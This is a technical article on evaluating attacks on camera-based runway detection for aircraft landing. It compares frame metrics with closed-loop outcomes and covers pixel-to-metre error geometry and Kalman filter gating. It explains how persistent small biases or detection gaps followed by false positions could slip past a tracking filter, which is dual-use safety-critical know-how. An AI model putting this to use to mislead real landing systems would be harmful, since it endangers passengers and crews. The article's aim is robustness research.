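# Closed-loop simulation of attacks on vision-guided aircraft landing

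## How a camera-guided landing works and how attacks on it are scored

Camera-guided landing, or vision-based landing, uses an on-board camera as a source of position while an aircraft lands. Software finds the runway in each image, uses its size and shape to work out where the aircraft is, and sends that position to the pilots or the autopilot. Automatic landing is decades old, and airliners usually do it with the instrument landing system (ILS), radio transmitters beside the runway whose beams mark the correct path. Many airports lack this equipment, and satellite navigation, the obvious alternative, can be jammed. A camera needs no transmitters on the ground and does not rely directly on satellites, which is why Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, treat it as a useful complement to both.

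The software that finds the runway is a neural network, a program that has learned its task from example images. An attacker can make such a network give a wrong answer by making certain changes to the image or to the scene in front of the camera. Researchers usually measure this weakness one image at a time. But an aircraft uses a long series of images to land, and its position when the camera takes each one depends on how it steered in response to the earlier ones.

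### The approach and the landing

On a normal approach, an airliner flies straight towards the runway and descends along a glide path about three degrees below the horizontal, losing one metre of height for every 19 metres it covers. It passes over the threshold, where the landing surface begins, and keeps heading for an aiming point farther along. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026), which presents a large public collection of synthetic runway images, places its reference point on the centreline 305 metres beyond the threshold. A three-degree path to that point crosses the threshold at a height of about 16 metres.

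Just above the runway, the pilot or autopilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. The main wheels then touch down, and during the roll-out the aircraft brakes while staying on the centreline. If something looks wrong before touchdown, the crew or autopilot can abandon the landing and climb away, which is called a go-around.

The images researchers use cover only part of the landing. Those in the LARD 2.0 dataset run from 6,000 to 280 metres before the runway threshold. At 280 metres, an aircraft on a three-degree path is still about 31 metres up, so the dataset has no views from the flare, touchdown or roll-out.

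### From one image to the next

Bougacha and colleagues chose an image width of 1,024 pixels so that the runway would still be recognisable from 6,000 metres away. Their sample scenario has a 60-degree field of view. At that distance, a runway 45 metres wide, a common width at large airports, spans about seven pixels.

The first stage is the runway detector, a neural network that draws a box around the runway. In the design Bougacha and colleagues describe, the software crops the image to this box, and a second stage looks for keypoints inside it. A keypoint is a runway feature, located in the image, whose position on the ground is known. Most systems use the runway's four corners. Some designs merge the two stages. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, use a single network that outputs boxes and corners together, each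 with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Their software keeps only the highest-scoring candidate, if its score is at least 0.25.

The system next computes the aircraft's pose, which is its position and orientation relative to the runway. This step is ordinary geometry and usually involves no learning. From the air, a runway looks like a trapezium that grows as the aircraft comes closer, leans to one side when the aircraft is off the centreline, and flattens when the aircraft is low. A perspective-n-point solver, the standard algorithm for this step, takes the four corners in the image and their surveyed coordinates on the ground, and computes the camera pose that best fits them. The solver has no built-in check for false corners, so it will still produce a pose if the network puts a corner in the wrong place.

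Prototypes differ in their details. *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System* (2023), for instance, describes a prototype with its camera on the tail. Its neural network finds only the rough location of the runway, and an older feature-matching method helps locate the runway's landmarks precisely.

Successive pose estimates fluctuate, and some are missing. Many systems therefore use a tracking filter, an algorithm that predicts the aircraft's current position from its motion and combines the prediction with the new estimate to get a value between the two. When an estimate is missing, the filter relies on the prediction. In the system of Klushyn and colleagues, the network also outputs an uncertainty for each corner. The software converts these into an uncertainty for the position, which the filter uses to weight the camera relative to the other navigation sensors. A system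 may also include an integrity monitor at this stage, a check that warns when the position estimate should not be used. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapted one from satellite navigation to reject faulty outputs during operation.

The last step applies the guidance law, the rule that turns the difference between the estimated position and the desired path into a command. If the estimate puts the aircraft eight metres right of the centreline, the command is a gentle bank to the left. The autopilot moves the control surfaces, the aircraft banks and drifts left, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place. In a typical system, this sequence repeats several times a second until the aircraft is on the ground.

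### How near such systems are to service

No airliner lands passengers this way today. Airbus (2026) announced its Vision Landing Application for the VivaTech fair in Paris in June 2026. The software analyses runway features in real time from on-board cameras. Airbus wants it to provide an additional, independent source of position that could guide pilots or the aircraft itself and might bring automatic landing to airports without advanced ground equipment. The company says the technology is "still in the research phase and far from commercial certification". SAE International's *How Airbus is Developing Artificial Intelligence for Future Cockpits* (2026) confirms that the demonstration took place, and the Spanish technology site Xataka points out that it was an exhibit to explain the idea and involved no aircraft landing.

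Airbus started a project on taxiing, take-off and landing by image recognition in 2018 and another on emergency operations and pilot assistance in 2020. A third, Optimate, started in 2023 and is due to end with an automated gate-to-gate mission on an A350 test aircraft. Airbus expects to decide on industrialisation and certification only after that mission. One remaining difficulty is that a network can fail without reliable warning. When Klushyn and colleagues ran theirs on a foggy approach to Charlotte, North Carolina, it failed in several frames, and its uncertainty estimates did not reliably reveal the failures.

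Unlike these prototypes, Garmin's Emergency Autoland is already in service and does not use a camera. It lands a small aircraft by itself when the pilot is incapacitated. According to the British Civil Aviation Authority's *Garmin Emergency Autoland* (2024), the system descends, flares and lands using satellite navigation and a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing radio waves off the ground. It then uses satellite navigation to hold the centreline during the roll-out. The US FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* adds that the system picks only airports with a published GPS or area-navigation approach. If the GPS signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight on and does not try to land until the signal returns.

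Garmin added the altimeter later. It first tried to fly the last part of the landing on GPS alone, Twin & Turbine (2019) reported, with mixed results that depended on that day's signal quality. This is consistent with *Development of an Autoland System for General Aviation Aircraft*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis that describes a radar altimeter and automatic throttle control as essential to conventional automatic landing.

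By the Civil Aviation Authority's count, more than 800 new aircraft had Emergency Autoland by the middle of 2024. *Epic E1000 AX Autoland Earns FAA Certification* (Ryan, 2026) reported that Epic Aircraft announced FAA certification of the system for its E1000 AX turboprop on 30 September 2026. None of these aircraft use camera images to estimate their position, so a misleading pattern on a runway would not affect the estimate. The attacks discussed here concern the camera-guided research systems and any products that may come out of them.

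### What counts as an attack, and the usual way to score one

In this field, an attack is a deliberate change to the scene or the image that makes the estimate wrong. Researchers have studied digital perturbations of the image data, printed or painted patterns, and projected light. For the aircraft, the method matters less than the effect on the estimate. The system may miss the runway, detect it in the wrong place, or detect it in the right place with its corners slightly shifted. Fog and glare can cause the same errors, and the rest of the chain responds to them the same way. Good results on ordinary images do not protect a network against attacks. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to attacks among three significant challenges for networks that already detect runways accurately on image and video datasets.

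Researchers usually test an attack on a set of runway images. They apply the attack to each image, run the network and score the results with frame metrics, which are computed on single images with no aircraft moving in response. Detection rate is the share of images in which the network finds the runway, and attack success rate is the share in which the attack produces the intended perception error. Intersection-over-union (IoU) measures how well the predicted box overlaps the true one.

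Some tests score the aircraft's computed position but still use stored images. Theau and Ducoffe drew 100 images at random from the LARD collection, rotated them as if the aircraft were banking by up to 30 degrees, varied the contrast, and searched for the settings that caused the largest position error. They studied natural disturbances rather than deliberate attacks, but the design of the test is the same. Their main score is the share of images in which the computed position stays within 1,000 metres of the true one, a very generous margin for an aircraft that has to land on a strip 45 metres wide. This is still a frame metric, because no aircraft flew using those positions.

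### The same attack, scored from a folder and flown

In an open-loop test, the perception output does not affect the next image, whereas in a closed-loop test it steers the aircraft and so determines the next image. The two kinds of test can give very different results.

In a folder of 100 attacked images, the attack might move the estimated position ten metres to the right of the true one in 30 images and have no effect in the other 70. If the network still finds the runway in every image, scoring these stored images gives a detection rate of 100% and an attack success rate of 30%. Neither rate depends on the order of the images.

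A closed-loop test runs the attack that produced those 100 images, but it has to generate new images as the aircraft moves. The simulator draws the first image, the chain turns it into a command, the aircraft responds, and the simulator draws the next image from the aircraft's new position. After a few steps, none of the original 100 images matches that position. Two approaches might both have a 30% attack success rate but end differently. If the 30 false estimates come singly, spread over the whole approach, the tracking filter may smooth most of them away and the aircraft lands close to the centreline. If they are the last 30 in a row, the autopilot steers left to correct for an offset that does not exist, and the aircraft may touch down as much as ten metres off the centreline. On a 45-metre runway, that leaves 12.5 metres between the nose wheel and the edge.

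The attack's effect might also change during the approach. A pattern that misleads the network from the centreline may stop working, or work better, once the aircraft has drifted to one side. The result of 30 images out of 100 depends on the viewpoints in the folder, and the aircraft sees the runway from a different set of viewpoints as it flies the approach.

Replaying video from a real flight does not close the loop, even with the tracking filter running. The images stay in order, so the test can reveal several bad images in a row, but the software's output cannot change the aircraft's recorded path.

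Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, write the closed loop as a rule for getting from one moment to the next, which in simplified form is

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\; o(x_t, e))$$

Here $x_t$ is the state of the aircraft at step $t$ (its position, heading, pitch and speed), and $e$ is the environment, such as the lighting. The function $o$ is the perception chain from camera to pose, and $f$ combines the controller with the physics of flight. An error in $o$ at one step changes $x$ at the next, which in turn changes the input to $o$. An open-loop test evaluates $o$ at states fixed in advance and does not use $f$.

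Testing a detector on saved images still has advantages. Anyone can run a new detector on the same saved images and compare the scores, and a poor score can be traced directly to the detector. A closed-loop test needs an image generator, an aircraft model and a controller, and a bad landing could be caused by any of them or by how they interact.

Closed-loop simulation makes it possible to use an outcome metric, a score computed on a whole simulated approach, such as where the wheels touch down. *FalconWing* (2025), for example, scores the landings of a small indoor aircraft by whether it touches down on the pad and how far from the centreline. Over ten simulated landings, a controller with access to the aircraft's true state missed the centreline by 0.15 metres on average, and the camera-based controller missed by 0.37 metres. Both landed on the pad every time.

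Li and colleagues tested whether a simulated aircraft stayed inside a series of shrinking boxes around the glide path, since leaving them would force a go-around. The aircraft started 2,300 metres out at a height of 120 metres and descended using only camera estimates, under different combinations of daylight and sun angle. It stayed inside the boxes in all 30 approaches under lighting that their analysis had marked as safe, but left them in eight of the ten approaches under the remaining lighting conditions. These runs tested only the effects of lighting, and no published experiment seems to have tested a deliberate attack on a runway approach in the same way.

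## Detection rate, intersection-over-union and the position errors they hide

Frame metrics measure whether the network found the runway in an image and how well its box fits. The landing depends on the size and direction of the error in the estimated position, which camera geometry links only loosely to those metrics. The estimate can be 15 metres to one side of the aircraft's true position even when the box has a passing score, and it can have no lateral error when the score is a fail.

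### How the scores work

Detection rate needs a rule for what counts as finding the runway. Some testers accept any box above a certain confidence. Others also require the box to overlap the true one by enough, and they measure the overlap with intersection-over-union. For a predicted box $P$ and a true box $T$,

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{\text{area}(P \cap T)}{\text{area}(P) + \text{area}(T) - \text{area}(P \cap T)}$$

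Intersection-over-union (IoU) is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two boxes with areas of 6 and 9 that share an area of 1, so their IoU is 1/14, or about 0.07. A detection usually counts as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5.

Detection rate ignores false alarms. A network that drew boxes around every taxiway as well as the runway would still reach 100%. Mean average precision (mAP) accounts for false alarms by combining precision, the share of the network's boxes that match a real runway, with recall, the share of real runways that have a matching box. If a test set contains 100 runways and the network draws 110 boxes, 90 of them correct, its recall is 90% and its precision 82%. To get the average precision, the tester ranks all boxes by confidence, calculates precision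 and recall at each step down the list, and averages the precision over the rising levels of recall. The "mean" is an average over object types, so it has no effect when runways are the only type. A number after the name gives the IoU threshold, so mAP50 requires an IoU of at least 0.5 and mAP75 at least 0.75. Without a number, mAP usually means the average of the results for thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

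An attack's success rate depends on which perception error the tester counts. If success means pushing the IoU below 0.5, an attack that moves the box in every image but leaves the IoU at 0.6 has a success rate of zero. The main runway studies report other scores, such as mAP under attack or the average error in the aircraft's pose.

### The test images

Most of this work uses one family of images. *LARD* (Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset with 14,433 synthetic training images from Google Earth Studio, showing 32 runways at 16 airports. The test set has 2,221 synthetic images of 79 runways at 40 airports, and 103 frames from videos of real landings, in which the team marked the runways by hand. All the synthetic views lie inside a cone around the normal approach, between about 150 metres and 5.6 kilometres from the aiming point and up to four degrees to either side.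 The main task covers only clear daylight and fully visible runways. Each label gives the pixel positions of the runway's four corners, so a tester can derive a box from them or use them directly.

LARD 2.0 is much larger, with around 110,000 images of runways at 260 airports, produced by five image generators. Bougacha and colleagues kept half of the airports for testing, so that no network would be tested on a runway used in its training. A standard detector, YOLOv8, reached an mAP50 of 0.967 on runways whose approach cone contained the aircraft. Its score fell to 0.812 at the stricter threshold of 0.75, and was 0.697 when averaged over all thresholds. The network therefore finds nearly every runway, but many of its boxes fit only roughly.

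Busy airports often have parallel runways, which makes scoring harder. An aircraft approaching one runway may be just outside the approach cone of its neighbour, and a box around the neighbour is then neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. Bougacha and colleagues put such borderline runways in a separate category and defined an extended mAP, or e-mAP. Once the network has produced its boxes, e-mAP counts as valid targets whichever set of borderline runways gives the highest score. A second YOLOv8, trained on borderline runways too, scored 0.870 at the 0.5 threshold when only the runways inside the cone counted, and 0.969 with e-mAP, for the same boxes. The first network's score fell from 0.967 to 0.965. By definition e-mAP cannot be lower than the ordinary mAP, so the published calculation presumably only approximates the maximum.

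Neither version of the score depends on which runway the aircraft has been cleared to use. If the network finds two parallel runways and both count as valid targets, mAP is the same whichever box has the higher confidence. Theau and Ducoffe's software keeps only the highest-scoring candidate. In a system built that way, an attack that reversed the order of the two boxes could switch the guidance to the wrong runway without changing mAP.

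Bougacha and colleagues also mention conformal mean average precision, a metric by Zouzou and colleagues that adds statistical guarantees to the boxes that runway detectors predict. Conformal methods use held-out images to calculate how much margin a prediction needs to be right at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. The guarantee holds only for new images that resemble the held-out ones, so a margin calibrated on ordinary approaches carries no guarantee for the different images an attacker produces.

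The source of the images also affects the scores. A detector trained only on images from the flight simulator X-Plane did well on other X-Plane images but poorly on images from the remaining four sources.

### Scores for disturbed and attacked images

Cohen and colleagues tried to prove how low the IoU could fall when the image changes slightly. They took 40 synthetic images of Reykjavík's domestic airport from the LARD collection, at distances of about 600 to 2,000 metres, and reduced them to 256 by 256 pixels. The network they tested was small and output a single box. An existing verification tool first calculated how far each edge of the box could move under any disturbance up to a given size. Their own method then found the lowest IoU possible for any box within those limits. This second step is exact because the IoU always falls as an edge moves away from its true place, so the worst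 box has each edge at one end of its permitted range.

The proof covers every disturbance of the given size, including the worst one an attacker could choose. When each pixel could change independently by up to 0.0004, the method certified an IoU of at least 0.5 for 97.2% of the images. The share fell to 75.0% at 0.0006 and 27.8% at 0.0008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, 0.0008 is about a fifth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary digital image. The network was more robust to uniform changes, and the method still certified 66.7% of images when the whole picture became brighter by up to 0.008. Along a sample approach, the guarantee was weakest when the aircraft was far away and the runway appeared small.

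An image without a certificate may still be safe from attack, because the calculated limits can be wider than the box's real movement. When Cohen and colleagues replaced their exact second step with simpler interval arithmetic, which gives wider limits, the certified share fell from 97.2% to 25.0% for the same network, images and noise of 0.0004.

Real attacks on larger detectors show how far the scores can fall. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) trained detectors with a limit on their Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. The limit applied to most of the network but not to the part that calculates the box coordinates. The paper compared these detectors with ordinary versions of two detector designs, SSD and FCOS, on LARD images. The clean scores come from the full test set and the attacked scores from 1,000 images.

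| mAP50 on LARD, in % | SSD | LipSSD | FCOS | LipFCOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.1 | 94.8 | 96.5 | 88.8 |
| Localisation attack (boxes in the wrong place or of the wrong size) | 1.6 | 20.3 | 2.2 | 37.4 |
| Vanishing attack (boxes disappear) | 16.0 | 47.7 | 5.2 | 82.4 |
| Fabrication attack (false boxes appear) | 4.3 | 45.8 | 7.5 | 87.7 |

These attacks were digital, and the attacker had full knowledge of the network. Their total size was so small that, spread evenly over the image, it would change each colour value by about a seventh of a brightness step. The constrained detectors lost much less, and LipSSD lost almost nothing on clean images. However, a localisation attack still left both constrained designs below 40%.

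The mAP50 scores give little idea of what would happen to an aircraft. SSD scores 16.0% under the vanishing attack and 1.6% under the localisation attack, but the two attacks cause different problems. When boxes vanish, the position estimates stop and the system can detect the gap, whereas when boxes move, the estimates continue and are wrong. The scores don't show how large the error is, because a box 20 metres to the side of a 45-metre-wide runway and a box 200 metres to the side both count as misses.

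*Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, from Lancaster University, measures error in the aircraft's estimated pose, which is closer to what a landing needs. Its network estimates six quantities: distance along the approach, lateral and vertical path angle, yaw, pitch and roll. Five participants trained a shared model without exchanging their images (federated learning), each using clean and attacked versions of 2,800 LARD images. On clean test images, the average error was 19.5% for synthetic views and 26.3% for real ones. Under seven kinds of attack, it rose only to 21.4% and 29.0%.

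The rise is small, but the same algorithms generated the attacked images for both training and testing, so the result may not hold for an unfamiliar attack. The paper also gives no common scale for converting distances and angles into percentages. An average of 21.4% might come from moderate errors in all six quantities or from one very large error, and a wrong roll angle has different consequences from a wrong lateral position.

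### Counting failures by how likely they are

All these averages weight every test image equally. In LARD 2.0 the positions are sampled uniformly from the approach cone, which at 6,000 metres extends more than 300 metres to either side of the centreline. A failure that far out lowers the score as much as one on the centreline, where a landing aircraft is far more likely to be.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) present the strongest of the frame-level approaches in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*. They tested a runway detector on X-Plane images, varying the glide path angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles. They also modelled how likely each combination is on a real approach. The angle is normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the weight for distance increases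 towards the runway.

Rendering an image for every combination would take too long, so the method builds a statistical model that predicts where the detector fails. In each round it tests three new positions: one where the model is least certain, one on the edge of a known region of failures, and one inside a region where failures look likely. After 333 rounds, the researchers estimated the probability of failure from a fine grid of positions $x_i$:

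$$\hat{p}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{\sum_i p(x_i)\, g(x_i)}{\sum_i p(x_i)}$$

Here $p(x_i)$ is the likelihood of a position, and $g(x_i)$ is 1 where the model predicts a miss and 0 elsewhere.

The detector missed the runway at 571 of the 999 positions tested, or 57.2%, mainly because the search was designed to look for failures. When positions were weighted by their likelihood under the researchers' approach model, the probability of a miss was 0.58%, so drawing 999 positions directly from that model would have produced about six misses on average. The same detector could therefore have had a detection rate of 43% or above 99%, depending only on how the test positions were chosen. At the time, the team was using the method to supplement certification work for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

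The test counted only missed runways, so a box or corner in the wrong place was not a failure. Moss and colleagues stress that the result depends heavily on the approach model, which is a serious problem when the aircraft is under attack. Their bell curve gives a position on a 4.5-degree path about a ninetieth of the weight of one on a 3-degree path at the same distance. That is reasonable if the aircraft is following its normal path, but false position estimates can steer it off that path and into positions to which the model gave almost no weight. The right weights depend on how the aircraft responds to the errors, so they cannot be worked out from single images.

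### From pixels to metres

A pinhole camera model is enough to convert an image error into a position error. It treats the camera as a single point through which light travels in straight lines to a flat image. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) uses the model to calculate how the image of a flat surface, such as a runway, changes when the camera moves. The model's main parameter is the focal length $f$, measured in pixels.

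If the camera points parallel to the runway, a point at range $Z$ and a distance $X$ to the side appears $fX/Z$ pixels from the middle of the image. An image error of $\delta$ pixels therefore produces a lateral error of

$$\Delta X = \frac{Z\,\delta}{f}$$

Range comes from the runway's apparent width. A runway of width $W$ spans $w = fW/Z$ pixels, so the system calculates the range as $Z = fW/w$. For a small error of $\delta$ pixels in the width, the range error is

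$$\Delta Z \approx \frac{Z^2\,\delta}{f\,W}$$

The range error caused by a one-pixel error in the runway's measured width grows with the square of the distance. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, which gives a 63-degree view on an image 2,448 pixels wide (the width of the original LARD images), a 45-metre runway spans only 30 pixels at 3,000 metres. At that distance, a one-pixel error in the runway's image position shifts the estimate 1.5 metres sideways, while a one-pixel error in its width changes the range by 100 metres. At 300 metres the runway spans 300 pixels, and the same errors are 0.15 metres sideways and 1 metre in range. If the system calculates height from the range and a three-degree viewing angle, the 100-metre range error also makes the height wrong by about five metres.

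Lower resolution makes these position errors larger. The sample scenario of LARD 2.0 has a 60-degree view across 1,024 pixels, which gives a focal length of about 887 pixels. At 6,000 metres, an error of one pixel corresponds to nearly 7 metres sideways or about 900 metres in range.

The lateral formula assumes that another sensor supplies the camera's heading. At a focal length of 2,000 pixels, turning the camera by one degree moves the runway 35 pixels across the image, as much as moving the aircraft 52 metres sideways when it is 3,000 metres from the runway.

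Networks can also respond unpredictably to small changes of viewpoint. Durand and colleagues studied a simple classifier that decides only whether a runway is visible, trained on LARD without any special protection. They could prove that its answer would stay correct under camera shifts of up to 10 centimetres for just 16% of test images, and under rotations of up to one degree for 1%. As with the IoU certificates, the lack of a proof for an image does not mean that the network fails on it. An airliner approaching at a typical 70 metres per second travels 7 metres between images at ten frames a second, so a certificate for 10 centimetres covers very little of its path.

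### A box ten metres to the side

Suppose the true runway is 45 metres wide and the predicted box has the right size and height in the image but lies 10 metres too far to the right. The two boxes share 35 metres of width and together cover 55 metres, so

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{45 - 10}{45 + 10} \approx 0.64$$

The result is the same at every range, because the runway and the shift grow in proportion in the image as the aircraft approaches. At the 0.5 threshold, the detection counts as correct, as does any other detection shifted sideways by up to 15 metres, a third of this runway's width. A system that takes its lateral position from the middle of the box would be wrong by the full shift.

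Now suppose the box has the correct centre but is 1.5 times as wide and as tall as the runway in the image. It contains the whole runway and has 2.25 times its area, so the IoU is 1/2.25, or 0.44. This counts as a miss, even though the lateral error is zero. But a system that estimated range from the width of this box would calculate 2,000 metres when the aircraft was actually 3,000 metres away.

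| Predicted box for a 45-metre runway | IoU | At threshold 0.5 | At threshold 0.75 | Lateral error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right size, 5 m to the side | 0.80 | correct | correct | 5 m |
| Right size, 10 m to the side | 0.64 | correct | miss | 10 m |
| Right size, 15 m to the side | 0.50 | correct | miss | 15 m |
| Centred, 1.2 times too large | 0.69 | correct | miss | none |
| Centred, 1.5 times too large | 0.44 | miss | miss | none |

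A stricter threshold helps only partly. At 0.75, the largest acceptable shift is still 6.4 metres, while a centred box that is 1.2 times too large fails. The strictest threshold in common use, 0.95, still allows a shift of more than a metre, though the LARD 2.0 camera cannot resolve a shift that small at 6,000 metres.

IoU is also the same for equal shifts to the left and right. Ten images with the box 10 metres too far right have the same average IoU as five with it 10 metres too far right and five with it 10 metres too far left. The position errors in the mixed set average to zero, but the first set has a bias, an error that keeps the same direction over many images. A lasting bias of 10 metres can shift the flight path by about 10 metres.

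Whether an attack produces such a bias depends partly on how its effect changes with distance. A 10-metre shift is about 7 pixels at 3,000 metres and 67 pixels at 300 metres. If an attack always moves the box by 7 pixels, the lateral error shrinks from about 10 metres at the first distance to about one metre at the second. If it makes the network detect a line on the ground as the runway's edge, the error in metres stays the same throughout the approach. An attack success rate computed over images from all distances does not distinguish these cases.

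The example assumes that the near threshold determines the width of the box and that guidance uses the middle of the box. With the wings level, the first assumption holds as long as the aircraft is between the extended lines of the runway's two edges, within 22.5 metres of the centreline. Farther out, the runway appears to lean so much that its far end sticks out on one side and widens the box. Many prototypes do not use the middle of the box for guidance.

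### Position from corners

In the two-stage design of Bougacha and colleagues, the box only sets the crop, and a second network finds the runway corners inside it, from which the pose is calculated. This can reverse the consequences. The oversized box that counted as a miss contains all four corners, so the estimated aircraft position may still be correct. Unless the software adds a margin when it crops, the box that is 10 metres too far to the right cuts off a strip of the runway, including the near left corner. The second network may then fail or give an unreliable location for that corner, and the resulting position error could be much larger or smaller than 10 metres.

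A perfect box does not guarantee good corners. Cohen and colleagues compared their results with those of Kouvaros and colleagues, who had verified a keypoint network of the kind used in the second stage. The box network kept its certificate for all images with pixel noise of up to 0.0002, while the keypoint network's limit was 0.00000001, which is 20,000 times lower. The keypoint network's limit was also 40 times lower for brightness changes, but the two networks had the same limit for contrast changes. The exact factors mean little because the two teams used different networks and methods, but the results show that a certificate for the box does not extend to the corners.

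The effect of a corner error depends on its pattern. If all four corners move one pixel to the right, the shape of the runway stays the same, and a solver that also has to work out the camera's heading will treat nearly all of the shift as a small rotation, with almost no effect on the position. If only the two near corners move, the runway leans, and a leaning runway is how an aircraft off the centreline sees it. For a runway of length $L$, the lateral error is then about

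$$\Delta X \approx \frac{Z\,(Z+L)\,\delta}{f\,L}$$

With a 3,000-metre runway and a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a one-pixel error at the near corners causes a position error of 3 metres at a range of 3,000 metres, twice the error from a shifted box. At 300 metres, the position error is less than 0.2 metres. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that this sensitivity is a drawback of labelling runways by their corners. They note that earlier work partly reduced it by supplying the known width of the runway, but they leave the problem outside the scope of the dataset. However, four corners give the solver more measurements than it needs to compute a pose, which makes a consistency check possible.

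For LARD 2.0, Bougacha and colleagues found that an error of a few metres at a runway corner would make a label unusable, and they corrected the runway coordinates separately for each image source. A detector tested against those labels can still be 15 metres off and pass an IoU threshold of 0.5.

### Where frame metrics are useful

Frame metrics are still good for comparing detectors. LipSSD's advantage over SSD under attack is a real difference between the networks, although it does not translate into metres of position error. The scores can also show where a detector is weak. Cohen and colleagues found the least stable boxes at long range, and Bougacha and colleagues plan to break their results down by distance. Proofs that cover every possible disturbance are already hard for a small network and a single image, and extending them to a whole flight is harder.

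Tests of attacks on landing systems could get more useful numbers from the same stored images. For each image, testers could report the signed lateral, vertical and range errors in metres, then group the results by distance from the runway. Theau and Ducoffe already calculate a position for each image, and their 1,000-metre limit could be replaced by one that tightens as the aircraft nears the runway. Images in which the network finds nothing have no position error, so testers would need to count them separately. They should also record how many occur in a row, because a system can cope with one missing estimate much more easily than fifty.

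## Missed detections, the tracking filter and other sensors

A tracking filter can bridge a few missed detections, but its prediction gets less accurate with each further miss. The filter can also reject a false estimate that disagrees strongly with its prediction. How much of an attack gets past the filter depends heavily on the timing of the errors.

### How the filter handles one image

Most tracking filters are versions of the Kalman filter, which stores an estimate of the aircraft's state and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty. The sideways position alone is enough to show the filter's steps.

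The filter first uses the last estimated position and speed to predict where the aircraft will be when the next image arrives. This prediction is $\hat{y}^-$, and its variance (the square of its standard deviation) is $P$. The variance grows during this step because gusts and sensor errors make the motion partly unpredictable.

The camera then supplies a measured position $z$ with variance $R$. The filter compares the measurement with the prediction and, in a common design, accepts it only if the difference is no more than three standard deviations:

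$$|z - \hat{y}^-| \le 3\sqrt{P + R}$$

This test is called a gate. If the measurement passes, the filter moves its estimate part of the way towards it:

$$\hat{y} = \hat{y}^- + K\,(z - \hat{y}^-), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

The gain $K$ is close to 1 when the camera is much more accurate than the prediction, and close to 0 when it is much less accurate. The correction reduces the variance from $P$ to $(1-K)P$. If the camera supplies no measurement, or the gate rejects it, the filter uses the prediction as its estimate and the variance stays at $P$. This is called coasting. Designers usually limit how long a filter may coast before it drops the track.

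Suppose the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 metre and the camera measurement 2 metres. The gate then extends 6.7 metres to either side of the prediction, and the gain is 0.2. The filter rejects a false position 10 metres from the prediction. It accepts one 5 metres away but moves its estimate by only 1 metre. The largest shift that a single image can cause is $3P/\sqrt{P+R}$, or 1.3 metres here. This limit is always less than three standard deviations of the prediction.

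Repeating an error across images overcomes that limit. If every image shows the same 5-metre error and the gain stays at 0.2, the estimate is 4.5 metres off after ten images.

A gap in detections also weakens the gate's protection against false positions. If coasting raises the standard deviation of the prediction from 1 metre to 4, the gate widens to 13.4 metres and the gain rises to 0.8. The false position 10 metres away now passes the gate and moves the estimate by 8 metres. Misses followed by a false position can therefore do much more harm than the false position alone. Frame metrics would not show this effect because they only count the two kinds of error.

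The filter also depends on the camera system's estimate of its accuracy. Klushyn and colleagues, whose landing system uses an extended Kalman filter (a version for nonlinear systems), warn that understated uncertainties can lead the filter to give unreliable camera estimates too much weight. If the network in the example reported a standard deviation of 0.5 metres instead of 2, the gain would rise from 0.2 to 0.8. The gate would narrow to 3.4 metres, but a 3-metre error would still pass and would move the estimate by 2.4 metres instead of 0.6.

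In the prototype described in *Falsification of a Vision-based Automatic Landing System*, the filter tracks landmarks in the image instead of the aircraft's position. The landmarks are the runway's corners from 800 to 20 metres away, and the aiming-point markings at closer range, where the corners start to leave the image. The filter uses new detections to correct its prediction if they are close to the previous ones, and otherwise uses the prediction alone. This stops sudden jumps, but detected landmarks that move a little in each frame could still pass.

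### What inertial sensors and altimeters add

Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the aircraft's own motion, so a pattern on the runway cannot affect them directly. They also make the filter's prediction more accurate. A filter without them might predict from a constant velocity, but an aircraft in a five-degree bank accelerates sideways at about 0.86 metres per second squared, so the prediction would be wrong by 1.7 metres after two seconds. With accelerometers, the filter can include this acceleration.

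Inertial sensors can bridge a short gap in detections almost perfectly, but they do poorly over a long one because their errors accumulate. A constant accelerometer error causes a position error that grows with the square of the time, so an error of 0.01 metres per second squared puts the position off by 2 centimetres after two seconds and by nearly 9 metres after 42 seconds.

Many navigation filters use the camera to correct the inertial sensors. The design in *Vision-Based Navigation I* (2011) has 15 state variables, including the constant errors of the accelerometers and gyroscopes. These corrections improve the filter's predictions when the images are genuine. Under attack, such a filter could treat a steady false drift as a sensor error and apply the wrong correction, which would make its predictions worse even after the false images stop.

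A radio altimeter limits errors in height. Over level ground, an altimeter accurate to a metre would reveal the five-metre height error that a one-pixel error in the runway's width can cause at 3,000 metres. Over uneven ground, the system would also need a terrain map.

Moving ten metres sideways over level ground does not change the altimeter reading. Satellite navigation or the beams of an instrument landing system could check the lateral position, but the camera is most useful where these are missing. The inertial sensors are still available, but they limit how fast a false lateral position can build up more than how large it can become. At ten images a second, an error that grows by 10 centimetres per image could pass the tracking filter's gate each time and reach 10 metres in ten seconds.

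### Why the order of misses matters

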